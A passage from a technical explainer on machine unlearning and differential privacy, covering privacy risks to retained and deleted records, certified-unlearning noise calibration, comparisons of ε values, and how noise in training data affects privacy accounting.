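They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary when deletion requests depend on the models. If a membership test can succeed against both the training and the deletion algorithm, the deletion bound ε cannot be near zero. But even a test whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 50 percentage points rules out only ε values below about 0.03 to 0.22, depending on the order of the divergence.

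Chourasia and Shah do not recommend DP alone, because it applies the same limit to every record, deleted or not. To limit a deleted record's influence to 0.01 with DP alone, the hospital would have to train on everyone's data at ε_dp = 0.01 and lose accuracy. With two bounds, it can train at ε_dp = 1 and then run additional noisy gradient steps on the remaining records until the deleted record's influence falls to 0.01. The noise that reduces this influence also protects the remaining patients.

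The number of extra steps grows only logarithmically with ε_dp/ε_dd. For a convex loss with a moderate condition number of 10, the formula gives about 180 passes over the data. Training from scratch on a million records with 10,000 weights takes about 650 passes.

### What deletions reveal about the people who stay

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) examines the harm to people whose data is not deleted. Suppose five patients have readings of 40, 45, 60, 70 and 90, and a hospital publishes the median, 60. If the hospital deletes the reading of 90 and publishes the new median, using the usual convention of taking the lower middle value, it publishes 45. This is another patient's exact reading, which nobody could have learned from the first release.

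The median gives away one person's value even before any deletion, so the leak could be blamed on the median itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a task that an organisation can perform once with DP, but that leaks almost the whole dataset once deletions begin. The data consist of ordinary records and identical marker records that the attacker controls. Each release gives noisy answers to one batch of counting questions about the ordinary records, such as how many belong to a certain group, and the number of markers determines which batch.

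The noisy answers to one batch of questions reveal little. But when the attacker deletes some markers, the task moves on to the next batch, which the organisation must also answer. After the last batch, the attacker has approximate answers to as many questions as there are possible records. The attacker then uses a reconstruction method from 2008 to turn these answers into a nearly complete list of the records present.

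The attack requires accurate releases and an attacker who controls the markers, sees every release and knows which questions each batch contains. Under those conditions, it works on any algorithm that performs the task, including one that never retrains. The paper describes the number of markers as small because it does not have to grow with the dataset, but at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the constants in the proof put it at roughly 50,000 if the reconstruction tolerates moderately noisy answers.

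The task is artificial, but a common clustering method also leaks. Cohen and colleagues simulated an organisation that splits numbers on a line into two groups, publishes each group's average and repeats the calculation after each deletion. The attacker owns a random share of the numbers and deletes them one at a time. Sometimes a deletion shifts the boundary just enough for one other person's number to change groups, and the movement of the averages reveals that number exactly. This happened several times in a run.

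Their proposed definition asks whether later releases add anything about those who stay. An algorithm A is "undeleted-safe" for up to k deletions if a simulator, given only the first output and the deleted values y₁, …, y_k, can imitate the whole sequence of outputs:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k)).

A hospital can meet this definition by publishing a total with DP noise once and then subtracting the value of each patient who leaves. Anyone who knows the first total and the departed values could do the same subtraction, so the updates reveal nothing new. One round of noise therefore protects the remaining patients however many others leave. Protecting the departing patients as well requires an error that grows at least logarithmically with the number of deletions. The exact median fails the definition because no simulator could determine that the next value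 down was 45.

The deletion definition deliberately permits whatever the first output reveals, and it does not protect the people who leave. For example, a public notice board satisfies it if users can remove their messages. The definition therefore supplements DP but cannot replace it, and an organisation that wants its first model to be private still has to train it privately.

Cohen and colleagues also object to the bound that Chourasia and Shah propose, because it covers each release separately. An algorithm could publish a random string of bits and, after a deletion, publish the same string with the deleted record added to it bit by bit. Each string alone is random, but together they reveal the record. Cohen and colleagues also find that the bound rules out exact totals and notice boards, which organisations may have good reason to offer.

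A follow-up paper, *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), defines deletion and privacy as separate conditions and requires both. The deletion condition requires that when two histories of additions and deletions leave the same surviving data, their outputs have the same distribution from that point on. The privacy condition requires the entire sequence of outputs to be differentially private, with one addition or one deletion as the privacy unit.

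For totals and other linear statistics, a standard method that reuses noise across time meets both the privacy and deletion conditions, with no more error than privacy alone requires, up to constants. Counting distinct values is harder. A private algorithm can keep its error small when few values come and go, by tracking past changes and adding only as much noise as they require. The deletion condition rules out that tracking because the algorithm can't retain erased history. Kaplan and colleagues prove that the error must then grow at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of updates, even if nobody deletes anything.

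### Unlearning a model that was trained with DP

Unlearning can also weaken an existing DP guarantee. Suppose the hospital trained its model at ε = 2 and now uses an ordinary unlearning method on the 50 departing patients. Many such methods fine-tune (continue training) the model on the retain set, here the other 9,950 records, to recover accuracy lost in unlearning. This uses the retained records a second time, so for them it is not post-processing. Without clipping and noise, the original privacy budget does not cover that second use.

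A single plain gradient step can leak information about a retained record. Suppose an attacker has the weights from before and after the step, which used a step size of 0.1. Subtracting one set from the other and dividing by 0.1 gives the exact average gradient of the retained records, up to its sign. An attacker who knows 9,949 of those records can subtract their contribution and recover the gradient of the last patient. This is the same calculation as with the two blood averages, and no finite ε bounds what it reveals. An attacker who has only the final weights would find this harder, because the noise from the original training still makes the starting weights uncertain. But many steps of fine-tuning can fit the model closely to individual retained records.

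By the same reasoning, a method that uses only the model and the forget set is post-processing for the retained patients and does not weaken their guarantee, provided that the choice of what to forget does not depend on their records. However, Radić and colleagues showed that such methods cannot always remove what they should.

Earlier work found the effect in models trained without DP. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one forget 200 images from one class, in 40 different selections. They then ran U-LiRA, a membership attack tailored to each image, on the images the models were supposed to keep. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, made nearly 70% of the retained images easier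 to identify as training data. Two of the strongest methods at the time did the same to over half of them. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on the retain set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that the leakage can also show up across the retained data as a population.

Removing the most unusual records can also leave others as the new outliers, which Carlini and colleagues called the "privacy onion effect" in 2022. DP training limits this effect but does not prevent it. If the hospital retrained at ε = 2 on the smaller dataset, a patient's actual exposure could still rise, but not beyond what ε = 2 allows.

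In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) tested whether retained records stay within their original privacy budget after unlearning. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 2 and ε = 6, then applied three unlearning methods, SUNSHINE, SSD and SalUn. In separate runs, they removed either the images most exposed to attack or the least exposed ones. Ignoring δ, DP requires ln(TPR/FPR) to stay at or below ε for every record, so a retained image above that limit would show the guarantee had failed.

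Measuring this for individual images takes a lot of compute. The standard attack, LiRA, trains about 512 models to compare how confident a model is in an image when it was trained with that image and without it. A-LiRA, which needs less compute, trains one model with the image and one without, and shows both 100 flipped, rotated or shifted copies of it. It fits a bell curve to each model's confidence scores and checks which curve better matches the highest score from the model under attack. On CIFAR-10, A-LiRA identified 10.3% of training images at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) using 0.5 GPU hours per image, while LiRA identified 9.7% using 4.8. Gu and colleagues then estimated each image's true positive rate (TPR) and FPR from 500 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

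All the forgotten images in the DP models became safer at both values of ε, but all three methods pushed some retained images over the limit. Removing the most exposed images caused more violations than removing the least exposed, and there were fewer violations at ε = 6. Gu and colleagues chart the share of failing images without stating an overall rate, so the audit is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

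The count of violations is also open to doubt. Their formal criterion compares TPR/FPR, rather than its logarithm, with ε. At ε = 2 that would flag images with a ratio above 2, although DP allows up to 7.4. They also use the threshold that gives the largest ratio for each image, and with only about 250 models on each side, chance alone will produce some high ratios. When they retrained without the removed images as a side test, they still counted retained images over the limit. If those models had DP guarantees of their own, a sound audit should have found almost none. The finding that unlearning raised the exposure of retained images is more credible, since it agrees with the results of Hayes and colleagues and with the theory.

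Hayes and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the retain set with DP, which restores a guarantee, though a weaker one, for people whose data remains. If the hospital's original training used ε = 2 and the private fine-tuning uses ε = 1, the total ε is 3, and the maximum TPR at 1% FPR rises from 7.4% to about 20%. Retraining from scratch at ε = 2 would bring the total to 4 for an attacker who holds both models.

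## Why does certified unlearning add noise to the model?

Certified unlearning adds noise because a fast update almost never produces exactly the model that retraining would, and the small difference can reveal information about the deleted record. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be adapted to hospital data. Suppose a model has one weight for every diagnosis code, and only one patient has a certain rare code. A model retrained without that patient gives the code a weight of exactly zero. An update that lowers the weight from 2 to 0.0001 removes nearly all of the patient's influence, but anyone who inspects the weights can still tell that somebody with that code was in the data. Adding random noise to every weight hides this, because a retrained model with the same noise would also have a small non-zero weight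 for that code.

### How much noise hides a gap

The model's owner first bounds the distance between the updated model and the retrained one, then adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise wide enough to hide it. For ε up to 1, *Less Noise, Same Certificate* uses the standard formula for the noise's standard deviation σ:

σ = (gap / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root is about 4.8. Suppose the "model" is the mean of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the owner leaves it unchanged after a deletion. If one number is deleted, the mean of the remaining numbers differs from the model by at most 0.001. At ε = 0.5, the noise then needs a standard deviation of about 0.01, which hardly matters. If fifty numbers are deleted, the difference can reach 0.05, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.48. Noise that large makes the answer useless, since the true mean lies between 0 and 1.

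The formula works because the noise turns both means into bell curves whose centres are very close. In the one-deletion case, the ratio of the curves' heights exceeds e^0.5 only for draws nearly five standard deviations or more from the centre. Fewer than one draw in 100,000 lands that far out, and δ allows for those draws.

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, as in DP training. With a million weights and ε = 1, the noise vector is about 4,800 times as long as the gap it hides, so a large model stays useful only if the owner can make that gap very small.

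### Updating the model before adding noise

An owner who still has the retained numbers can move the old mean towards the new one before adding noise. Recomputing the mean would be simpler, but most models have no formula for the answer, so the owner usually takes gradient steps on the retain set instead. With a squared loss and a step size of one half, each step halves the remaining gap to the new mean.

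| Gradient steps before the noise | Noise for 1 deletion | Noise for 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0097 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

Ten steps reduce the noise needed for fifty deletions by a factor of about a thousand, at the same ε and δ. The main families of certified unlearning differ in how they make this update and how they prove a bound on the deleted data's remaining influence.

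### A Newton step with a randomised training objective

Guo and colleagues remove records from linear classifiers such as logistic regression using a Newton step, the kind of Hessian correction that Sekhari and colleagues later used. Sekhari and colleagues add noise to the weights after the step, whereas Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss during training.

The random tilt hides the error from the Newton step. This step leaves a small gradient, which would be zero at the exact minimum of the retained loss. The updated model is therefore the exact minimum for the retained data under a slightly different tilt. If the random tilts vary much more than that small difference, nobody who sees the model can reliably tell whether it came from retraining or removal.

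For logistic regression on n records, the leftover gradient after one removal is at most about 1/(λ²n), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01. The leftover gradients add up over successive removals, and the owner has to retrain once the total passes σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the tilt. At σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 0.23, which allows 22 removals. The worst-case bound is very pessimistic. On handwritten digits, a bound computed from the actual data was several orders of magnitude smaller, and the true error was smaller still.

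On a scene classification task with about a million photographs, a model at ε = 1 supported more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% for every user from the start, because the random tilt and the heavier penalty apply during training. Methods that add noise only after a removal request avoid this initial loss.

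The certificate also assumes that training reached the exact minimum. When Benarroch and colleagues stopped training a regression after 1,000 steps, the Newton certificate gave ε of about 4,000, which guarantees nothing. It became competitive only after about 5,000 steps.

A single Newton step can also be too inaccurate when a model has about as many weights as training records. In that setting, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one step needs so much noise that it damages parts of the model that should stay intact. For one deletion from n records, the required noise scale is of order 1/√n after one step and 1/n after two. With a million records, the second step cuts the noise about a thousandfold.

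Requests that arrive one after another make this harder because each update starts with the error left by the previous one. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, work out how many Newton steps each deletion needs, again for models with about as many weights as records. One step is enough to certify each released model separately if the owner keeps a private, noise-free copy of the model between requests, but it takes two if the owner has to continue from the noisy published model.

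Certifying the whole series of releases together takes one more step in each case, and the noise must be wider by a factor of the square root of the number of releases, or ten times wider for 100 deletions. This stronger certificate still compares the series with a series of retrained models carrying the same noise, so it doesn't cover anything an attacker could learn by comparing those retrained models with each other.

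Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, add less noise in directions where the retained data vary a lot, because an error there changes predictions most. They take repeated Newton-type steps toward the optimum on the retained data and set the noise in proportion to the remaining distance. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as that distance shrinks, so reducing the noise to a very small amount takes little extra computation.

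### Gradient steps followed by noise

Newton steps need the Hessian, or at least products with it, which take a lot of computation for large models. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), by Neel and colleagues, instead uses ordinary gradient steps on the retain set, as in the example of the mean. For a strongly convex loss, deleting m of n records moves the minimum by at most mL/(λn), where L is an upper bound on the size of one record's gradient and λ is now the smallest curvature of the loss. Each step shrinks the distance to the new minimum by a fixed factor. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, a standard step size multiplies the distance by 0.9, so 66 steps shrink it a thousandfold. The owner then adds noise once. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), the work per request stays constant or grows logarithmically with the number of earlier requests.

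Other methods add the noise first and fine-tune afterwards, or add a little noise at every step. Fine-tuning on the retain set after adding noise is post-processing with respect to the forget set, so it can't weaken the certificate. It can also repair some of the damage from the noise, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

### Noisy fine-tuning with clipping

To bound the gap after a gradient step, most of these proofs need the loss to be smooth, with a known limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Without one, a single step could push two nearby models far apart. Nobody can compute a useful limit for a modern neural network. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the assumption by clipping:

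1. Shrink the trained weights, if necessary, to a vector of length at most C₀. Any two models are then at most 2C₀ apart.
2. Compute a gradient on the retain set and clip it to length C₁. With learning rate γ, one step can push two models apart by at most another 2γC₁, whatever the loss looks like.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the weights, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the certificate reaches the target ε.
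4. Fine-tune normally on the retain set, without clipping or noise.

For T noisy steps, the variance needed at each one is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The noise variance per step is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, that means 200 steps, each with about 1/45 of the variance needed if noise were added to the clipped weights only once. The total variance is about four times that of the single addition. The gain comes from training between the noise additions, which gives the model a chance to recover.

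The procedure looks like DP-SGD, but it clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each record's gradient. It treats the retained records as public and gives them no privacy guarantee.

Koloskova and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with a network of 20,000 weights, deleting a random 10% of the images at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps and reduced accuracy to almost zero, but fine-tuning recovered it quickly. With clipped gradients, the model reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data and 50% after 23, while retraining took 18 and 30 passes. They also tested a larger network that had already been trained on public photographs, so only its last layers needed unlearning. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, that model reached 60% after 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining. DP-SGD with group privacy never passed 20% on CIFAR-100,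 even with a much looser budget of ε = 50.

A thought experiment in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) suggests why unlearning has only a modest advantage over retraining. The clipping proof holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If noisy fine-tuning at ε = 1 reaches a certain accuracy in 95% of runs, the certificate implies that the same procedure reaches it in at least 86% of runs when started from random weights. Starting from random weights is retraining, so unlearning can hardly be much faster than the best retraining method. Dolgova and Stich note that the argument fails if a slightly lower success rate would take much less training. If the argument holds, some of the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured probably come from a better starting point than standard retraining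 uses, and would be available without the old model.

The proofs may also overstate how much noise is necessary. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested a variant by Koloskova and colleagues that clips the weights instead of the gradients at every step. On CIFAR-100, with certified ε values of 1, 10 and 100,000, the audit's lower bound on leakage was always ε = 0. An ε of 100,000 gives practically no guarantee, so either the noise hides far more than can be proved or the audit was too weak to detect the remaining influence of the deleted data.

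### Setting the noise by the retained data

Several papers from 2026 reduce the noise while keeping the certificate at the same ε. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* does this by using the retained data to bound how far a deletion could have moved the particular model. This is possible because an unlearning certificate compares two models that share the same retain set, whereas DP has to protect against the worst possible dataset.

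The median shows how much noise this can save. Take 999 retained numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding any one number between 0 and 1 moves their median by at most 0.0005. In the worst dataset, with 500 zeros and 499 ones, adding another 1 moves the median from 0 to 0.5. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an owner who leaves the median unchanged needs noise of about 0.005 for the evenly spread numbers, but about 4.8 to cover the worst case. For the mean, this at most halves the noise, because one number in a thousand can never move the mean far.

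Differential privacy can't set the noise level from the data in this way, because two neighbouring datasets would get different levels of noise, and the level could reveal which dataset the owner had. In unlearning, the updated model and the retrained model get the same level of noise, since the owner computes it from the same retained records.

For regression models, noise set from the retained data can be smaller than noise set for the worst case. The reduction depends on how strongly the retained data curve the loss, compared with the curvature guaranteed by the penalty on large weights alone. If the data make the smallest curvature ten times larger, an unchanged model needs ten times less noise. After a Newton step the factor is cubed, so the noise falls a thousandfold. In tests on handwritten digits with a weak penalty, worst-case noise left the classifier near random guessing, while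 noise set from the retained data let it perform close to a retrained model.

The owner needs the full retain set for this calculation, and computing the curvature or spacing efficiently is still an open problem. Because the noise depends on the retained records, it may not protect them.

### Setting the noise by the deleted record

Benarroch and colleagues adapt the noise to the record that someone asks to delete. An ordinary scan has barely moved the weights, so its removal needs little noise. When training has no randomness, the owner can keep one running total per record. At each training step, they multiply it by the factor by which a step shrinks the distance between two models, then add the length of the record's push on the weights. The final total is an upper limit on how far the record can have moved the model. Further steps on the retain set shrink that limit, and the noise only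 has to hide what is left.

They tested the idea on a regression that predicts distances in indoor photographs, trained with a little noise on 38,400 image patches. Exact totals are impossible with noisy training, so they proved bounds that hold with high probability for this kind of regression. At ε = 1, the noise for a typical patch was one eleventh of the single level that would cover every patch, and for 98.9% of patches it was at most half that level. At ε = 0.1, the test error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they examined, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres with DP training. An error of 3 metres is still large for a photograph of a room, so some deletions at that ε remain impractical.

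The guarantee covers one fixed request and does not extend directly to a series of requests. The noise level also reveals something about how unusual the deleted record was, and Benarroch and colleagues separately calculate the privacy loss from disclosing that level. Extending the bounds to deep networks remains unsolved.

### Using gradients from the forget set

Most certified gradient methods use the forget set only to decide how much noise to add. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the forget set to move the model closer to the retrained model before adding the noise.

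At the original minimum, the gradients of all the training records average to zero. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the average retained gradient at that point is therefore −1/99 times the average forget gradient. Each update takes the gradient of a random retained record at the current weights, subtracts the same record's gradient at the original weights, and subtracts 1/99 of a forget record's gradient at the original weights. While the weights have moved only a little, the retained record's two gradients nearly cancel, which removes most of the randomness of sampling. On average, the forget record's term adds back the retained gradient at the original weights that the update subtracted, so the average update equals the ordinary gradient on the retain set.

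With less randomness, the model gets closer to the retrained one in the same number of steps, so less noise is needed at the end. In theory, halving the target error doubles the number of steps, whereas under the best earlier bound for a certified gradient method it quadrupled them. In experiments with logistic regression on handwritten digits, every method was limited to ten passes over the data. The new method had the lowest excess error at every forget-set size from 0.1% to 10%. The gap was more than tenfold below 1% and approached a hundredfold at 0.1%. With only five passes, the new method had a higher error at 10% than uncertified methods, which add no noise.

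The noise setting in the ten-pass comparison corresponds to ε of about 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a fairly loose guarantee. In most of the experiments, Van Waerebeke and colleagues could not compute a proven bound on the gap, so they measured it directly and gave the measurement to every method that needed it. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the certificates in those runs rely on a measurement rather than a proven bound. The theory covers only strongly convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks.

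### Adding noise to one part of the model at a time

Noisy fine-tuning can severely damage larger networks. Dolgova and Stich applied it to a small vision transformer (a type of neural network) on CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to adding noise to millions of weights at once, which overwhelms the clipped gradient.

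One method divides the space of weights into blocks and runs the noisy phase on one block at a time while the others stay fixed. The noise on each affected weight is no smaller, and the privacy losses of the blocks add up to the same total. But with ten equal blocks, the noise vector at any step is about a third as long. Accuracy dropped less during unlearning and recovered better afterwards, with similar results for two, four and ten blocks. When one whole class of CIFAR-10 images was deleted, the block method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

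Part of the improvement over the original method comes from a different bound on the starting gap. Koloskova and colleagues allow for any two models within the clipping radius. Dolgova and Stich trained ten pairs of models, with and without some of the data, and used a cautious estimate of the distance between them. Their own thought experiment also no longer applies to their method, because the certificate doesn't cover a random starting point. However, the stated ε holds only if the true distance is within the estimate. If later runs show that the estimate was too low, the owner can recompute a weaker ε for the finished model without repeating the unlearning.

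### Which ε does a paper report?

The ε in these certificates measures how closely the updated model matches the retrained one. It is a different quantity from the ε of DP training, although both usually appear in an (ε, δ) pair.

| | Training ε | Unlearning ε |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Trained with a record and trained without it | Updated after a deletion and retrained, often with the same noise added to both |
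| People protected | Everyone in the training data | Only those in the forget set |
| Records covered at once | Usually one | Usually the whole forget set |
| Release covered | The original model and anything computed from it alone | The updated model |
| Ordinary training, then exact retraining | No finite value | 0 |

The last row is the extreme case, because exact retraining is perfect unlearning and yet the original model may leak any patient's record.

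The training ε and the unlearning ε can also differ for the same DP model. If the hospital trained at ε = 1 and leaves the model unchanged after ten deletions, simple group privacy gives an unlearning ε of 10. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* shows that a stable retain set can lower this ε without changing the model. If the retained data limit the effect of ten deletions to a tenth of the worst case, the unlearning ε is about 1 for the ten records together, though the training ε for each patient is still 1.

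Some methods need both a DP ε and a removal ε. Guo and colleagues trained a network with DP to extract features from photographs of house numbers, then put a linear classifier with certified removal on top. They proved that the unlearning ε of the whole system is the sum of the two. In their experiment, the classifier's ε was about a tenth of the extractor's, so reporting it alone would have understated the total by a factor of about eleven. At a total ε of about 0.1 with ten removals, the combined system was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with DP. The classifier needed much less noise and could partly correct for the extractor's noisy features.

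A paper that reports a single ε should therefore say which guarantee ε measures, how many records it covers, and whether the bound on the gap is proved or estimated. Koloskova and colleagues report ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, which covers 5,000 deleted images as a group and gives no protection to the other 45,000. VaultGemma's ε = 2 covers every training sequence, but only one at a time.

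## What happens to the privacy budget when the training data is noisy?

Noise in the training data lowers the privacy budget only if someone calibrated its size to a known bound on the data, so that a stated ε holds. Each record then has a privacy guarantee before training starts, and the guarantee also covers any model trained on the noisy records. Blur, typing errors and random speckle whose size was chosen for convenience are uncalibrated, so they make the data less accurate without giving a useful guarantee. The usual accounting for DP-SGD includes neither calibrated nor uncalibrated noise in the data.

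### Calibrated noise protects each record separately

Survey researchers have long used a method called randomised response for questions that people may not answer truthfully. Suppose the hospital wants to record whether each patient smokes. For each patient, a program stores the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1 it stores the truth 73% of the time, so a smoker is e (about 2.7) times as likely as a non-smoker to have a stored "yes". The hospital can still estimate how many patients smoke, because it knows how often the program flips an answer. If 40% of the stored answers are "yes", the estimate is about 28%.

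Researchers call this local DP because the guarantee applies to one record before anyone combines it with others. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* that it holds even if all the other respondents conspire against the patient.

The trained model inherits the guarantee by post-processing. Let a be the probability that training produces a model in some set S when the stored answer is "yes", and b the probability when it is "no". The model depends on the patient only through the stored answer, so the probability of a model in S is

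0.73a + 0.27b for a smoker, and 0.27a + 0.73b for a non-smoker.

For any a and b, neither of these can be more than 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times the other. This holds for any training program, however long the hospital runs it.

Records with many values need much more noise. *DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) describes the standard method, in which the owner divides ε equally among the d values in a record and adds Laplace noise (random numbers from a sharply peaked distribution) to each. The noise on each value has a scale of d/ε times that value's range. With ε = 1, a single blood reading between 0 and 100 gets noise of around 100. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so at the same ε the noise on each value has to be about 3,072 times the full range from black to white.

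A large crowd of noisy records can hide one person better than the noise on that person's record alone. Erlingsson and colleagues study an intermediary that shuffles the noisy reports and removes anything that identifies the sender. By one of the bounds they use, if a million yes-or-no answers each have a weak local ε of 4, the total count has an ε of about 0.11 at δ = 10⁻⁶. This stronger guarantee holds only if the attacker can't link reports to people. If the intermediary leaks those links, the weaker local guarantee still applies.

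Local guarantees usually follow the replacement convention, which doesn't fit deletion. The number of records in a noisy dataset can also reveal that someone has left, and *Making AI Forget You* (2019) raises this as a general problem with using DP for deletion. Erlingsson and colleagues avoid the replacement convention by comparing each noisy report with a fixed reference distribution that stands for an absent person. For the smoking question, the reference is a fair coin, and ε falls from 1 to 0.62. In practice, the hospital would have to replace each deleted record with a dummy record drawn from that reference.

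### Uncalibrated noise

Gaussian noise of variance 0.32 on a CIFAR-10 image, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, looks like a lot of noise. Its standard deviation is 0.57, more than half the range from black to white, and researchers have used noise of this size to test unlearning. The guarantee it gives is easy to work out. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove that Gaussian noise on a number that can change by at most Δ has a concentrated-DP value of

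ρ = Δ²/(2σ²),

and that the ρ values of separate releases add up. Each colour value can change by at most 1, so it contributes 1/(2 × 0.32), or about 1.56. An image has 3,072 of them, and the total is 4,800.

Bun and Steinke's conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), turns this into an ε of about 5,270 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is too large to rule anything out. That is the worst case, an all-black image compared with an all-white one, but ε is still large for images that are much closer together. If two photographs differ by only 0.1 in every value, ρ is 48 and ε is about 95. To reach ε = 1 for any pair of images, the noise would need a standard deviation of around 270. A person can't see much in an image with noise of 0.57, but a program that compares it with a known original can combine evidence from all 3,072 values.

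The calculation works only because the image values are bounded and the noise has a known distribution. Neither is true of a scan taken through a smudged lens or a diagnosis that a doctor mistyped, so the calculation gives no ε for them.

Some researchers count randomness already in the data towards privacy, but they have to weaken the definition of DP to do so. Standard DP protects against an attacker who knows every other record and could find one person's coin flip by subtracting the others from a published total. If the attacker knows none of the other flips, their randomness hides that person's flip. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) assumes an attacker who is uncertain about the data, and in one of its examples a dataset of more than about 1,350 records needs no added noise. It also finds that when the natural randomness isn't enough, data owners can add less noise than standard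 DP requires. A hospital could use this definition, but it would have to defend the assumption about what an attacker knows, and patients' relatives and employers often know a good deal.

### Noisy records in DP training

An owner can also train with DP-SGD on records that already carry noise. DP-SGD has its own accounting, in which software adds up the privacy cost of every training step. The formula that Jarin and Eshete give for the noise is

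σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

where q is the share of records in each batch, T is the number of steps and c is a constant. Nothing in it depends on what the records contain. The accountant assumes that one record can always push the weights by the full clipping length. A noisy scan can produce just as long a clipped gradient as a clean one, so the noise in the scan doesn't reduce the bound. A hospital that trains at ε = 2 on noisy scans gets a certificate for ε = 2, as it would with clean ones.

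Privacy accounting already makes use of randomness other than noise in the data, such as the random choice of records for each batch. If a step has ε = 1 for the records in its batch and the batch holds 0.5% of the data, the step's ε for the whole dataset is only ln(1 + 0.005 × (e − 1)), or about 0.0086. According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), newer accountants that track the distribution of the privacy loss numerically give tighter bounds than the older composition theorems. Switching to one of these can lower the reported ε without any change to the training, but it still makes no use of input noise.

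Calibrated input noise nonetheless gives the final model a guarantee that the accountant's ε doesn't include. Input noise followed by DP training is at least as private as the stronger of the two. The input guarantee carries over to the model by post-processing, as above. For the training guarantee, we can fix the noise on all the other records. Two datasets that differ in one record then have noisy versions that also differ in one record, and DP training protects that record whatever the noise. The privacy inequality still holds after averaging over the noise. So a hospital with ε = 1 for its records and ε = 2 for its training can state ε = 1 for the model, as long as both figures use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. DP-SGD papers mostly define neighbours by adding or removing a record, while local guarantees mostly define them by replacing one.

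The argument for the training guarantee also requires independent noise on each record. If the hospital sets the noise level from the largest value in its data, changing one record could change the noise on every other record. The guarantee would then have to cover two datasets that differ in every record.

When both guarantees have δ = 0, the combination is better than either one. In the smoking example, suppose the stored answers carry randomised response at ε = 1, and a second program flips each stored answer again at ε = 1 before anyone uses it. The final answer is true if neither step flipped it or both did, which has probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 0.607. The ratio of 0.607 to 0.393 is 1.54, and its logarithm is 0.43. For any two steps of this kind the combined value is

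ε = ln[(e^(ε₁+ε₂) + 1) / (e^ε₁ + e^ε₂)],

and Erlingsson and colleagues also analyse a local randomiser followed by a second DP step.

| ε of the input noise | ε of the second step | Combined ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.3 |

The gain is large when both steps are private and almost disappears when one is much weaker than the other. This formula doesn't directly cover DP-SGD, which has a positive δ, but the simple rule about the stronger guarantee does. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) studies more generally when random post-processing strengthens a guarantee. Gaussian noise is the easiest case, since two rounds with variance 0.32 are the same as one round with variance 0.64. For the CIFAR-10 image, the second round would halve ρ from 4,800 to 2,400.

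*Stabilization of Perturbed Loss Function* (2025) is a partial exception to the rule that privacy accounting ignores existing noise. It describes a training method that adds noise to the coefficients of the loss function instead of to the gradients. Its analysis finds that if the input noise is large enough, then with probability at least one half, the method needs less DP noise for the same level of privacy. It is hard to base a guarantee on a saving with that probability, but the result suggests that the accountant for DP-SGD leaves out some real protection.

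### Fresh noise at every epoch

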